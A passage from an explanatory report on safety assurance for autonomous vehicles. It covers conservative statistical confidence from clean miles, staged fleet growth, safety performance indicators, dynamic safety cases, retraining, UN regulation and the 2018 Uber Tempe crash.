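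- It puts 90% on exactly $\varepsilon$. Of all the cars that meet the assessor's belief, this one is the least likely to have a clean record.
- It puts 10% on a rate just above $p$. Of all the cars that fail the claim, this one is the most likely to have a clean record.

After $n$ miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is then

$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-\varepsilon n}}{0.9\,e^{-\varepsilon n} + 0.1\,e^{-pn}}$$

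This reaches 95% when the first term is 19 times the second, so

$$n = \frac{\ln(19/9)}{p - \varepsilon} \approx 69 \text{ million miles}$$

The result changes a great deal with the starting belief:

| Belief before testing that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Clean miles needed for the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

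In the last row, the assessor's opinion replaces the road test altogether. The calculation uses conservative assumptions for everything the assessor left unspecified, but it accepts the stated belief without testing it, so the result depends on whether anyone can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods (the case for which Littlewood and Rushby developed their probability of perfection), and on how often similarly verified systems turned out to be sound. Past systems give reason for caution. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

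The method is also highly sensitive to failure. With the 90% belief, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, because the worst prior changes. Under the new prior, a good car almost never kills anyone, so a death suggests that the car is bad. The lowest death rate a good car could have is another starting belief. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death in $10^{15}$ miles, and a limit of one in $10^{12}$ would lower the 1.6 billion to about 920 million.

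### One chance in ten on the first flight

On the first day $n$ is zero, so confidence in the claim is whatever the assessor believed beforehand. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show what this means for a new type of aircraft. Suppose a safety argument proves that the chance of a mishap is at most one in a million per flight, and the assessor is 90% confident that the argument is correct. If it's wrong, the chance could be anything up to certainty. The upper bound for the first flight is therefore

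$$0.9 \times 10^{-6} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.1$$

That bound is 100,000 times the advertised risk, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the argument. The bound falls quickly once the aircraft flies, because an aircraft that was nearly certain to crash would already have crashed. After 100 safe flights, the bound is about one in 2,500.

Bishop and colleagues recommend adding backup arguments, which support weaker claims with more confidence. If the assessor is 99% confident that the chance of a mishap is at most one in 1,000 even when the main argument is wrong, the bound for the first flight falls from one in ten to about one in 900. For the city car, a speed limit of 5 m/s in the first weeks could support such an argument. At that speed the car stops in less than 7 metres even on wet leaves, so the developers' mistake about the road's grip would matter much less.

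### When more clean tests lower confidence

These calculations treat every mile as an independent test. But real miles resemble each other, so a car that has driven the same dry streets a thousand times has passed something closer to one test than to a thousand. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor include doubt about independence among their prior beliefs. Confidence then rises at first but can fall as failure-free tests continue to accumulate.

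A simplified version of their example shows why. The claim is that a system fails on at most one demand in 10,000. Before testing, the assessor considers three possibilities:

- The system is good and fails once in 100,000 demands (75%).
- The system is slightly worse than the claim, and the tests are independent (24%).
- The system is slightly worse than the claim, and the tests are so alike, or so bad at recognising failures, that it will pass all of them (1%).

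| Clean tests | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 50,000 | 98% |
| 200,000 | 91% |
| 500,000 | 34% |

Passing the early tests rules out a bad system, provided the tests can detect failures. But even a good system should fail about five times in 500,000 demands, so a perfect record over that many demands is suspicious. The only remaining explanation that predicts such a record is that the tests are worthless.

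A system much better than one failure in 100,000 is often the more plausible explanation for 500,000 clean tests, but the assessor never stated a belief in such a system, and the method counts only stated beliefs. If the 75% had referred to a system with no faults, confidence would have kept rising, to about 99%. This helps with a simple shutdown system, but nobody expects a neural network to be faultless. A few failures can also help, because they show that the tests can produce a failure and that somebody notices when they do. Without failures, the developers need other evidence that the tests are varied and correctly scored before they add more.

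### One car, then three, then nine

Companies deal with uncertainty at launch by starting small and expanding in stages. Waymo, for example, had opened its robotaxi service to the public in 10 American cities by early 2026 (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, a proposal from San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA), would build such stages into permits and let regulators return a company to an earlier stage.

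How fast may a fleet grow? Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, replace the question of the lifetime accident rate with a more modest one: what is the chance of any mishap in the next period? In their basic model, the assessor believes with probability $P$ that the car's self-driving functions will never cause a mishap. Otherwise the car is flawed to an unknown degree. Let $u$ be the chance that a flawed car would have got through its past operation without a mishap. If the next period contains $k$ times as much driving as the past, the chance of a mishap in it is

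$$\frac{(1-P)\,(u - u^{k+1})}{P + (1-P)\,u}$$

The method then takes the value of $u$ that makes a mishap in the next period most likely. A very dangerous car would already have had a mishap, and a barely flawed one will probably survive the next period too, so the worst case lies in between. With $P = 0.8$ and $k = 3$, the worst value is $u \approx 0.61$, which gives about a 10% chance of a mishap. An assessor who accepts a 10% risk can therefore allow three times as much driving as the car has already completed.

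Bishop and colleagues apply this to a road vehicle that nobody expects to be perfect. The decision maker is 80% confident that it will have at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, which is close enough to "never" for a small fleet. Each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month:

| Month | Cars | Clean vehicle-months by the end | Further vehicle-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
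| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, the 39 vehicle-months last another 4.3 months. A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster because it has more cars each month. With $k = 5$, a constant fleet that has run for a year is covered for the next five years, but a fleet that has grown steadily from nothing is covered for only about 17 months.

The table lists no permitted driving for month 1. The formula's limit is three times past driving, which is zero before the first car starts. In the worst case, that car has a 20% chance of a mishap, twice what the decision maker was willing to accept. The formula can limit how fast a fleet grows, but it can't justify putting the first car on the road.

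Bishop and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A single mishap invalidates the argument, and the model assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change. They consider the approach suitable for the whole life of machines in controlled places, such as mines, but only for the early operation of cars on public roads.

### Koopman's objection

Koopman rejects this reasoning for public roads. His talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) argues that pure bootstrapping, in which mishap-free testing justifies more testing, exposes other road users to undue risk. He makes the same objection to phased releases and to arguments that a system is "probably perfect". An outline of the talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), adds that "safety testing" without a driver in the car is unsafe and that bootstrapping won't fix this.

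The example above supports his point. By the end of month 3 the cars have driven 130,000 kilometres. Cars that average one accident per million kilometres, 100 times the rate the decision maker hoped for, would have an 88% chance of getting that far without one, and a 32% chance of an accident in the next 39 vehicle-months. The 10% limit is correct as an average over the decision maker's beliefs, but a pedestrian meets one particular design, and if that design is bad, the driving so far would probably not have revealed it.

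Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead. In a list of what an acceptable deployment needs, Koopman (2023) includes a transparent argument based on evidence, feedback from the field to deal with remaining uncertainty, and safety during road testing itself. So new evidence should bear on particular claims in the safety case, and the absence of crashes isn't enough. (Safety performance indicators are a way to organise this.)

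Despite what the word "bootstrapping" suggests, the two sides agree that safety can't be derived from miles alone. Bishop and colleagues' formula allows no further driving without some prior belief in the car, and that belief has to come from verification, simulation and closed-track testing, which are also the evidence for a safety case. They cite Koopman's work on updating safety cases during operation and describe their own as fitting the same pattern. The 2025 paper *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* summarises their position as that staged release is inevitable because claims made before launch have a real chance of being wrong. It doesn't suggest that they think staged release is sufficient.

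The papers disagree about who may accept the remaining risk, an ethical question that no formula will settle. Bishop and colleagues leave the acceptable level to the decision maker, and their 10% is only an example. Koopman wants policies that "do no harm" and denies that future benefits justify taking chances now. Koopman and Widen add that a good overall average isn't enough if the car transfers risk to vulnerable people, such as pedestrians.

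They also differ over what counts as new evidence. In the basic model, a month with ten near misses and no crash counts as clean. Bishop and colleagues allow a stricter definition of "mishap" that includes near misses, which would remove much of this difference, but developers would then have to detect near misses reliably. For the city car, it seems sensible to require a safety case and a trained driver before month 1, and to use the formula afterwards as an upper limit on growth. A good month would then permit expansion only if the claims in the safety case still held.

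### Scoring a monitor from its log

All these methods need a count of failures. Crashes are easy to count, but somebody has to work out afterwards which of a monitor's decisions were wrong. Reviewers need different ways to identify missed alarms and false alarms, such as those in Salako and Muhammad's synthetic log.

If the monitor allowed the planned path and nothing else intervened, reviewers can find missed alarms by checking whether the car then met a safety condition fixed in advance, such as a minimum gap.

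If the monitor intervened, reviewers can't observe what would have happened otherwise. A safe stop doesn't prove that stopping was necessary. They have to reconstruct the drive from the data recorded before the alarm and simulate what the car would have done without the intervention, perhaps including how other drivers would have reacted. The count of false alarms therefore depends on a simulator. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that such reconstructions may not be definitive, but their calculations assume that every verdict is correct.

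Some logs record that the monitor failed but not whether it missed an alarm or raised a false one. The main finding, from August 2026, is that this omission doesn't affect the safety claim while the monitor has no failures, but after one failure it can make the claim far too optimistic.

Suppose the assessor's only belief about a good monitor is that its total error rate is very low but not zero. A good monitor might then never miss an alarm, and all its rare errors might be false alarms. If the log shows a missed alarm, the car's monitor can't be of this kind. The worst case is now a bad monitor, and no amount of further clean operation restores confidence. If the log records only that one failure occurred, a good monitor could have produced it, and confidence recovers with further clean operation. An assessor who knows only that there was a failure therefore ends up more confident than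 one who knows it was a missed alarm, although both used a method that is supposed to be conservative. The method is guaranteed to be conservative only with respect to the evidence used in the calculation.

The infinite penalty comes from a very weak starting belief. Most engineers could defend a stronger one, that any learned monitor will sometimes make each kind of error. An assessor who starts from that belief can regain confidence after a failure, but it can still take a long time. In one of Salako and Muhammad's cases, the monitor made about $9 \times 10^{11}$ correct decisions before its first failure. An assessor who knew the type of failure needed about $10^{13}$ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an assessor who didn't. At ten decisions per second, one car would need more than 2,800 years just to reach that first failure, so these figures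 are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for predicting how a real fleet would perform.

The remedy takes comparatively little work. Developers should record the type of every failure. Where old logs don't include the type, assessors can repeat the calculation for every possible mixture of types and use the lowest result. Two unlabelled failures require three calculations.

### From winter to summer

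Developers would like a good record to count for a new city, season or software version. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much further testing this would require for a car that has already driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough to support the human-level claim there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, the claim holds there without further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million clean miles in the second city. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the first city required, because the assessor no longer has a direct belief about how safe the car is in the second city.

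*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a method similar to Salako and Muhammad's to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. In the example, difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one run in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer run in 1,000. With 200 failure-free summer runs, the reported confidence in this claim rises from 84.4% to about 89.9% as the number of failure-free winter runs increases from 0 to 1,000.

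Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe these values as guaranteed minimums, but they are too high for that. With no winter runs, the two-rate calculation used for the 69 million miles applies directly:

$$\frac{0.8\,e^{-0.02}}{0.8\,e^{-0.02} + 0.2\,e^{-0.2}} \approx 0.827$$

With 1,000 winter runs, the following beliefs meet all the stated conditions and give a confidence of only 0.847:

| Probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
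|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | every run | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | never | just over 1 in 1,000 |

The second row could not plausibly describe a real car, but the stated beliefs don't exclude it. The winter record therefore adds at most two percentage points to the guaranteed confidence, whereas the published figures suggest more than five. Giving old evidence partial credit is still sound, and an assessor who can justify excluding that row would gain more confidence from the old evidence.

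The city car faces the less favourable change, from a dry summer to wet leaves in November. Its developers have no reason to believe that November is at least as safe as the summer, so no number of summer miles can raise their guaranteed confidence for the autumn.

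## How is a false claim found and the safety case revised?

The city car's proof about stopping distances assumes more grip than wet leaves provide, so its safety case contains a false claim once the leaves fall in November. If the developers never reopen the safety case after launch, they may not notice until a car hits something. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed that developers keep revising the case for as long as the system operates. Airlines and other operators already tracked hazards and measured safety performance. The new idea was to use those measurements to revise the safety argument, so that somebody could trace a bad result to a particular claim.

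The proposal includes a lifecycle for this work. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) later divided it into two loops. The inner loop runs during a mission, when the system reassesses its risk and may take emergency action. The city car's gap monitor is part of this loop. The outer loop runs between missions, when people decide whether to change the system, its indicators or the safety case.

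### A number, a threshold and a claim

The outer loop needs a signal that a claim has failed. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this purpose, but defines them only as performance metrics related to safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI more strictly, as a measured value and a threshold whose comparison must bear on a claim in the safety case. If the value is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to correct the case.

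Suppose a camera misses 1% of objects. Without a threshold, nobody can tell whether that is acceptable, because the answer depends on how many of those objects the other sensors detect. A company can easily set a threshold for smooth cornering, but if no claim in the safety case depends on it, a poor score doesn't refute any of them. Koopman and Kane would call the cornering score a key performance indicator, which may be useful but isn't a safety performance indicator (SPI).

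Many SPIs make sense only for a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the one allowed. Unlike a runtime monitor's alarm, which triggers immediate braking in one car, an SPI breach across the fleet may require no action from any individual car.

The best indicators change before anyone gets hurt. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a catalogue of documents behind the UN's vehicle rules, the European Commission reported in October 2026 on tests with recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Crashes scored as more dangerous than normal driving in about 88% of comparisons using following distance and about 83% using time to collision. However, following distance would give no warning about the cyclist from the side street.

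### Twelve slippery stops

An SPI could have exposed the city car's mistake as follows (the numbers are illustrative). The claim is that the road allows braking of at least 6 m/s² in 99% of emergency stops. The cars can measure this whenever their anti-lock brakes engage, because the tyres are then at the limit of their grip. The developers count how many of the fleet's last 150 such stops fell short of 6 m/s², and the SPI is breached if more than five did. If the claim is only just true, they should expect one or two shortfalls, and six or more will occur by chance only 0.4% of the time.

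In November the count reaches 12, and in the worst stop the car brakes at only 3 m/s². The developers don't yet know the cause, but they limit the cars to 9 m/s on wet days. At that speed, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² stops in 18 metres, which is exactly its two-second gap.

Then they look for the cause. Worn tyres, a faulty sensor or new brake software could all have produced the same count, and each would need a different repair. But the stops came from 12 cars with tyres of different ages, and 11 of the stops happened after rain on streets lined with trees. A test car with new tyres can also brake at only 3 m/s² on one of these streets. The road is therefore the cause, and the claim was already wrong about autumn when the developers wrote it.

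Correcting the claim means revising other parts of the safety case. The car needs 45 metres to stop on wet leaves, so the 30-metre safe gap and the network's 40-metre reporting requirement are both too short. The developers could retrain the network to detect vehicles from farther away, or limit the car to 14 m/s on these streets when they are wet, so that it stops in just under 40 metres. The lower limit delays passengers by a few seconds and keeps the network's test results valid, but it leaves almost no margin.

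Whichever they choose, they need new evidence before lifting the emergency limit of 9 m/s. They measure more stops on wet leaves, replay recorded drives to count the extra alarms, and check in simulation that the earlier braking doesn't endanger the cars behind. They release the change to a few cars first, with a new SPI for the claim that wet streets allow braking of at least 3 m/s².

### A safeguard that weakens without an accident

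The leaves were there whether or not the developers knew about them. Operators can also make a claim false by gradually relaxing safeguards for understandable reasons, such as getting aircraft off a runway sooner. If no accident follows, the changes look harmless, although the risk may have risen above the approved level. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) calls this practical drift and compares it to driving with the traffic when everyone exceeds the speed limit.

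Their example, like He and Schumann's, is an aircraft that taxies by itself using a neural network. The danger is that it runs off the side of the runway. Several safeguards, called barriers, are meant to prevent an initial problem from leading to this outcome. One barrier, the perception failover, should disengage the network when it can't be trusted, for instance because the runway markings are hidden. Another is emergency braking. A barrier's integrity is the probability that it works when needed.

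The failover passed 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated integrity before deployment is 24/32, or 75%. Suppose the operator then lets the aircraft stray farther before the failover acts, and that it fails to act as originally required in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations on a wet runway at dusk. The update simply adds the new results to the old ones:

$$\frac{24 + 6}{32 + 10} = \frac{30}{42} \approx 71.4\%$$

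(This is the mean of a beta distribution, whose two parameters count successes and failures.) Denney and Pai update the chance of hidden markings in the same way and feed both results into a model of how the aircraft could leave the runway. They then suppose that the operator also delays the emergency braking, which lowers the braking's integrity to 96%.

| | Before deployment | Failover relaxed | Emergency braking relaxed too |
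|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the failover | 75% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Chance of hidden markings | 5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Chance of leaving the runway, per 100,000 taxi operations | 1.6 | 2.4 | 24 |
| Risk compared with the baseline | 1 | 1.49 | about 15 |

After the first change, the risk stays in the same category of the official risk matrix, so reporting only the category would miss the difference. The ratio of 1.49 shows it, and Denney and Pai suggest plotting this ratio over time to detect drift. After the second change, the risk is about 15 times the baseline and does not meet the safety target. An aircraft at this level of risk would still have a 79% chance of completing 1,000 taxi operations without leaving the runway, so the operator would probably see nothing wrong without measuring the barriers.

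Denney and Pai invented the numbers to show the method, and some are inconsistent. The failover is supposed to act when the markings are hidden. If it had to act in all ten operations, the markings were hidden ten times, but Denney and Pai count four. If the markings were hidden only four times, the failover failed every time it was needed. Correcting the inconsistency makes the risk from hidden markings 2.2 or 1.8 times the baseline, depending on the reading, compared with 1.5 on their figures. A developer who copies the method has to count how often each barrier was needed as well as how often it failed.

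Their failover threshold is also too sensitive. It allows two failures in ten operations, but a failover that still works exactly 75% of the time would exceed this limit in 47% of ten-operation periods.

The update has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that the barrier's strength never changes. If the 75% had come from 3,200 tests instead of 32, the same ten operations would have lowered it only to 74.95%, even though the relaxed failover worked in just 60% of them. A long record from before a change can therefore hide the effect of the change. It seems safer to report the recent results separately as well.

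### Keep counting the old way

When the operator relaxes the failover, Denney and Pai insist that the metric defining a failure stay as it was, so that late responses still count as failures even though the operator now permits them. Engineers may want to relax the metric to match, because the aircraft is now supposed to stray farther before the failover acts.

Suppose all four late responses fall within the new limit. Under the relaxed definition of failure, the failover has succeeded ten times out of ten, and its estimated integrity rises from 75% to 34/42, or 81%. The safety case would show a stronger barrier just after the operator had weakened it. If the operator relaxed the limit again a year later and engineers redefined failure to match, the indicator would improve again.

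The operator can still make the change while keeping the old metric. Denney and Pai think relaxing the failover may be acceptably safe in their example. The old metric shows how far the system has moved from the one that regulators approved, so somebody can decide whether to allow the change. If the city car's developers shorten the two-second gap, they should keep recording how often the car comes closer than two seconds.

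### What retraining does to old test results

Sometimes the repair does require a new network. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) explain in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that even a small change in the training data can alter a network's behaviour unpredictably. The old safety case may therefore not apply to the retrained network.

A better overall score doesn't solve this. Suppose the old detector missed 50 people in 1,000 recorded encounters and the new one misses 40. The new detector might still miss 25 people whom the old one found, and if most of those are children, the update has made the car more dangerous for children.

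Brake tests, the hazard analysis and the accuracy of the labels on old pictures remain valid as evidence because they don't depend on the network. The detector's test results depend on it, and so do the thresholds of any monitor that developers calibrated on the old detector's mistakes.

Under current practice, developers would have to repeat all six stages of AMLAS, the method that produced the stop-sign requirements. Picardi and colleagues propose "transfer assurance" to reduce this work. As in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's procedure, developers derive monitors from the original safety case, and people assess any change that a monitor reports. If they decide to retrain the network, they try to limit how much of it changes, then redo only the affected parts of the safety case.

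One of their examples shows why the assessment needs people. A classifier is right 87% of the time and encounters a type of object once every 10 hours, so it makes an error about once every 77 hours. If the object becomes twice as common, errors come about every 38 hours, although the classifier is as accurate as before. Developers could retrain it or keep the system away from places where the object is common, as the city car's developers could lower a speed limit. If they restrict where the system operates, the safety case covers a narrower use and the network's test results still apply.

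The proposal is least convincing for partly retrained networks, where it would save the most work. Engineers can keep most layers of a network fixed and retrain only the rest, and Picardi and colleagues hope that evidence about the fixed layers will still apply. But the retrained layers can combine the same features differently and change the answer for any picture. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for assuring a partly retrained network, and that no guidance exists on whether to collect more data, relabel the old data or restrict the system's use. For now, developers should test a retrained detector in full and look for other ways to save work.

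Software can help keep track of claims and their evidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that attaches machine-readable notes to each claim, such as which monitor checks it, how much confidence it needs and how much work renewing its evidence would take. If a monitor reports a violation, the software marks the claim as reopened. After a change, an impact analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers plan new proofs, simulations or reviews for the invalid ones.

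The researchers have so far built only the part for use before deployment. Their tool rewrites the safety argument whenever the results of certain formal checks change, and they demonstrate it on a robot that inspects a nuclear store. This is useful because engineers mostly maintain safety cases by hand, which is expensive and leads to many errors. But the tool can't check whether the engineers verified the right property. If they had proved that a vehicle always keeps a two-second gap, the tool would copy that result into the argument whether or not two seconds was enough.

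### Shadow runs and rollback

A new component can pass its own tests and still fail in the system around it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, therefore apply four checks to every new version of a robot's skill:

- Can the rest of the system still use it?
- Do the existing rules still constrain it sufficiently?
- Does it behave worse than the old version, or less safely?
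- Do the fallback, the safe stop and the return to the old version still work?

Developers can easily forget the last check. A new planner for the city car might brake later and more smoothly than the old one, leaving the fallback too little room to stop.

A new version that passes the early checks goes through a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then a shadow run, in which it works alongside the old version but doesn't control the robot. If it does well, it takes over under monitoring. The system can return to the old version at any stage.

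Qin and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm, with six rounds of upgrades and 15 repetitions. When new versions took over immediately, the arm completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of the activations were unsafe. With the checks, it completed 67.4% and no activation was unsafe. Even if the 90 rounds were independent, the true rate of unsafe activations could still be as high as about 3%. The shadow runs revealed 40% of the regressions that sandbox tests alone did not show.

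Rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases in which a version went wrong after activation, so it can't serve as a guaranteed remedy in a safety case. Rollback helps only if the new software caused the problem. The city car's old software was wrong about wet leaves too, so returning to it would bring back the false claim.

### Tightening, loosening and adding rules

Developers can revise a monitor by tightening a rule, adding a missing one or loosening one. These changes need different evidence, and their mistakes show up in different ways:

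| Change | Example | Evidence needed | Likely sign of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten | A 45-metre gap on wet leaves | Measured stops on that surface and a count of the extra alarms | Needless braking, often within days |
| Add | Slow down at side streets with a blocked view | Near misses at such places, a sensor that can detect the cyclist in time, and a check against the existing rules | Needless braking, or near misses that continue |
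| Loosen | A 1.5-second gap on dry streets | Evidence that the newly permitted situations are safe | No alarm before a crash |

Tightening is usually the safest of these changes, although extra braking gives the car behind more chances to hit the city car.

A missing rule is harder to notice because no existing monitor checks for the danger. Denney, Menzies and Pai conclude that the design is incomplete if the risk of an accident rises even though every known cause and barrier performs as expected. In the city car's fleet, the indicators for braking, following distance and detection might all look good while near misses with cyclists become more common. To detect this, the developers need at least one SPI that counts all near misses, whatever their cause.

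Loosening a monitoring rule is the riskiest change, and frequent false alarms create pressure to do it. Passengers complain about needless stops, and engineers can point to hundreds of alarms after which nothing happened. In some of those cases, nothing happened because the car braked, and engineers need a simulation to identify them.

Even when every label is correct, a long run of false alarms doesn't show that all future alarms of that kind will be false. Suppose engineers correctly judge that all of the last 1,000 alarms were false. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such alarms are real. If the fleet raises 10,000 of these alarms a year, up to 30 could still be real dangers, and a loosened rule might miss all of them.

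The 1.5-second gap also shows how little margin a reasonable change can leave. At full speed it is 22.5 metres, exactly the distance in which the city car stops on a dry road if it brakes at 7.5 m/s². If the car manages only 7 m/s², it hits a stationary van at 3.9 m/s (14 km/h). A rule that is too strict produces complaints, and the developers soon hear about them. A rule that is too loose produces fewer alarms, which looks like an improvement until the crash. (On the Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel in one tank, an apparent attempt to avoid false alarms had silenced the backup warning.)

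Never loosening a rule would also be a mistake, because people learn to disregard frequent warnings, as crews on that aircraft did with its fault messages. The developers can reduce the risk by loosening the rule only where they have evidence, for example on dry streets with measured grip. They can also run the looser rule in shadow for some months while the old one keeps control, and review every case in which the two disagree, since these cases matter most and are far fewer than the hours of driving.

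Thresholds can also loosen through arithmetic. Denney, Menzies and Pai give a formula for how many events of some kind to allow in the next $k$ missions. If developers planned for $m$ events in $N$ missions, the allowance is

$$t = k \times \frac{m}{N}$$

Suppose the plan assumes 10 events in 1,000 missions, and so allows two in the next 200. If eight occur, the formula updates the rate to 18 in 1,200, or 1.5%, and allows three events in the following 200 missions. The allowance grows because the system did badly, which makes sense for a forecast but not for a safety limit. Denney and colleagues therefore also compare the resulting accident risk with a fixed target, and recommend stopping operation if the risk exceeds it.

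### Was the safety case invalid all along?

Traditionally, developers are not supposed to update a safety argument often. The reason, according to Denney, Menzies and Pai, is that an argument that needs an update after the system has operated was invalid to begin with.

This description fits the city car. Leaves fell on those streets every autumn before the launch, so the developers could have measured the grip. Passengers and pedestrians bore a risk that nobody had approved, and calling the safety case "dynamic" doesn't excuse that. The promise of later updates can even make things worse if a company uses it to justify launching with claims it could have tested first.

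The objection is much weaker when the world changes. Suppose the city allows fast electric scooters in its cycle lanes two years after the launch. A claim about how fast cyclists approach a junction may have been true on the first day and false now, and the safety case would become invalid if nobody updated it. An update also doesn't always correct a mistake. When the failover's estimated integrity moves from 75% to 71.4%, the original figure may have been a reasonable estimate from 32 tests.

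Denney and Pai's approach also answers part of the objection, because the approved level of risk stays fixed. If new data raise the estimated risk above that level, the operator has to improve the system or restrict its use. A company that wants to accept more risk instead needs a different approval.

A regulator can learn little from the number of updates to a safety case without knowing the reasons for them. The regulator could ask the developers to record, for each revision, whether the claim was false from the start or became false later. If many claims were false from the start, the review before launch was probably poor, and the regulator should also trust the untested claims less.

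### Who has to approve a change?

UL 4600 requires developers to include everything related to safety in the safety case. Under Koopman and Kane's definition of a safety performance indicator (SPI), developers must correct the safety case when an SPI is breached. But UL 4600 is a voluntary standard, so the power to stop a release has to come from law.

The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 exist in two versions with different legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. As of early December 2026, it is not in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The Korea Herald puts the membership at 62, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections. That seems unlikely, because the members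 that voted in June were unanimous.

The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that the regulation has no effect in a country until that country adopts it through its own procedures. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't adopt it. NHTSA is instead collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and monitoring after deployment.

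According to Sidley's summary of the draft, a manufacturer must present a safety case showing that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, and run a safety management system with regular independent audits. After deployment, it must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use the findings to refine its list of hazards. The authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the adopted version as still based on the safety case and the safety management system.

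The rules therefore require manufacturers to learn from operation, but countries differ on who must approve the resulting changes. In the European Union, an authority approves a vehicle before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly acts afterwards, for example through recalls.

How to treat a retrained network is still under discussion. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities regulate how a manufacturer manages its AI, including how it controls changes, which would avoid requiring a new approval for every model update. A British paper found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. GlobalAutoRegs lists both documents. A guide to applying the rules, dated 13 November, covers monitoring after deployment and the structure of safety cases.

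The Dutch proposal would let manufacturers fix a problem with wet leaves without waiting months for official approval. But approving a company's process is weak protection if even a small change in the training data can have effects that nobody predicted, and it would treat tighter and looser rules alike. A better arrangement would let manufacturers tighten a rule or restrict a vehicle's use at once and report it afterwards, but require them to get the authority's agreement before they loosen a rule or release a retrained network that performs a safety function.

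## Have revised rules worked on public roads?

Outsiders can follow only a few revisions of a robotaxi's rules from the first failure to the result. In most of these cases, cars failed again afterwards, either from a different cause or because the revision rested on another false assumption. The evidence comes from accident investigators, the press, and recall reports that companies write about their own vehicles. It shows what the cars did much more clearly than why they did it. Waymo's recall reports on school buses, flooding and freeway construction all leave the field for the cause blank, although some partly explain the cause elsewhere.

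### A pedestrian with no predicted path

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks.

The software gave most objects it recognised a goal, such as "continue along this lane", and predicted their paths from the goal and their earlier positions. It gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk or to an object it couldn't identify, and it treated unidentified objects as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's label, it also discarded that object's earlier positions. The log shows the result:

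| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
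| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the system changed her label, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a monitor that checked only for such failures would have raised no alarm.

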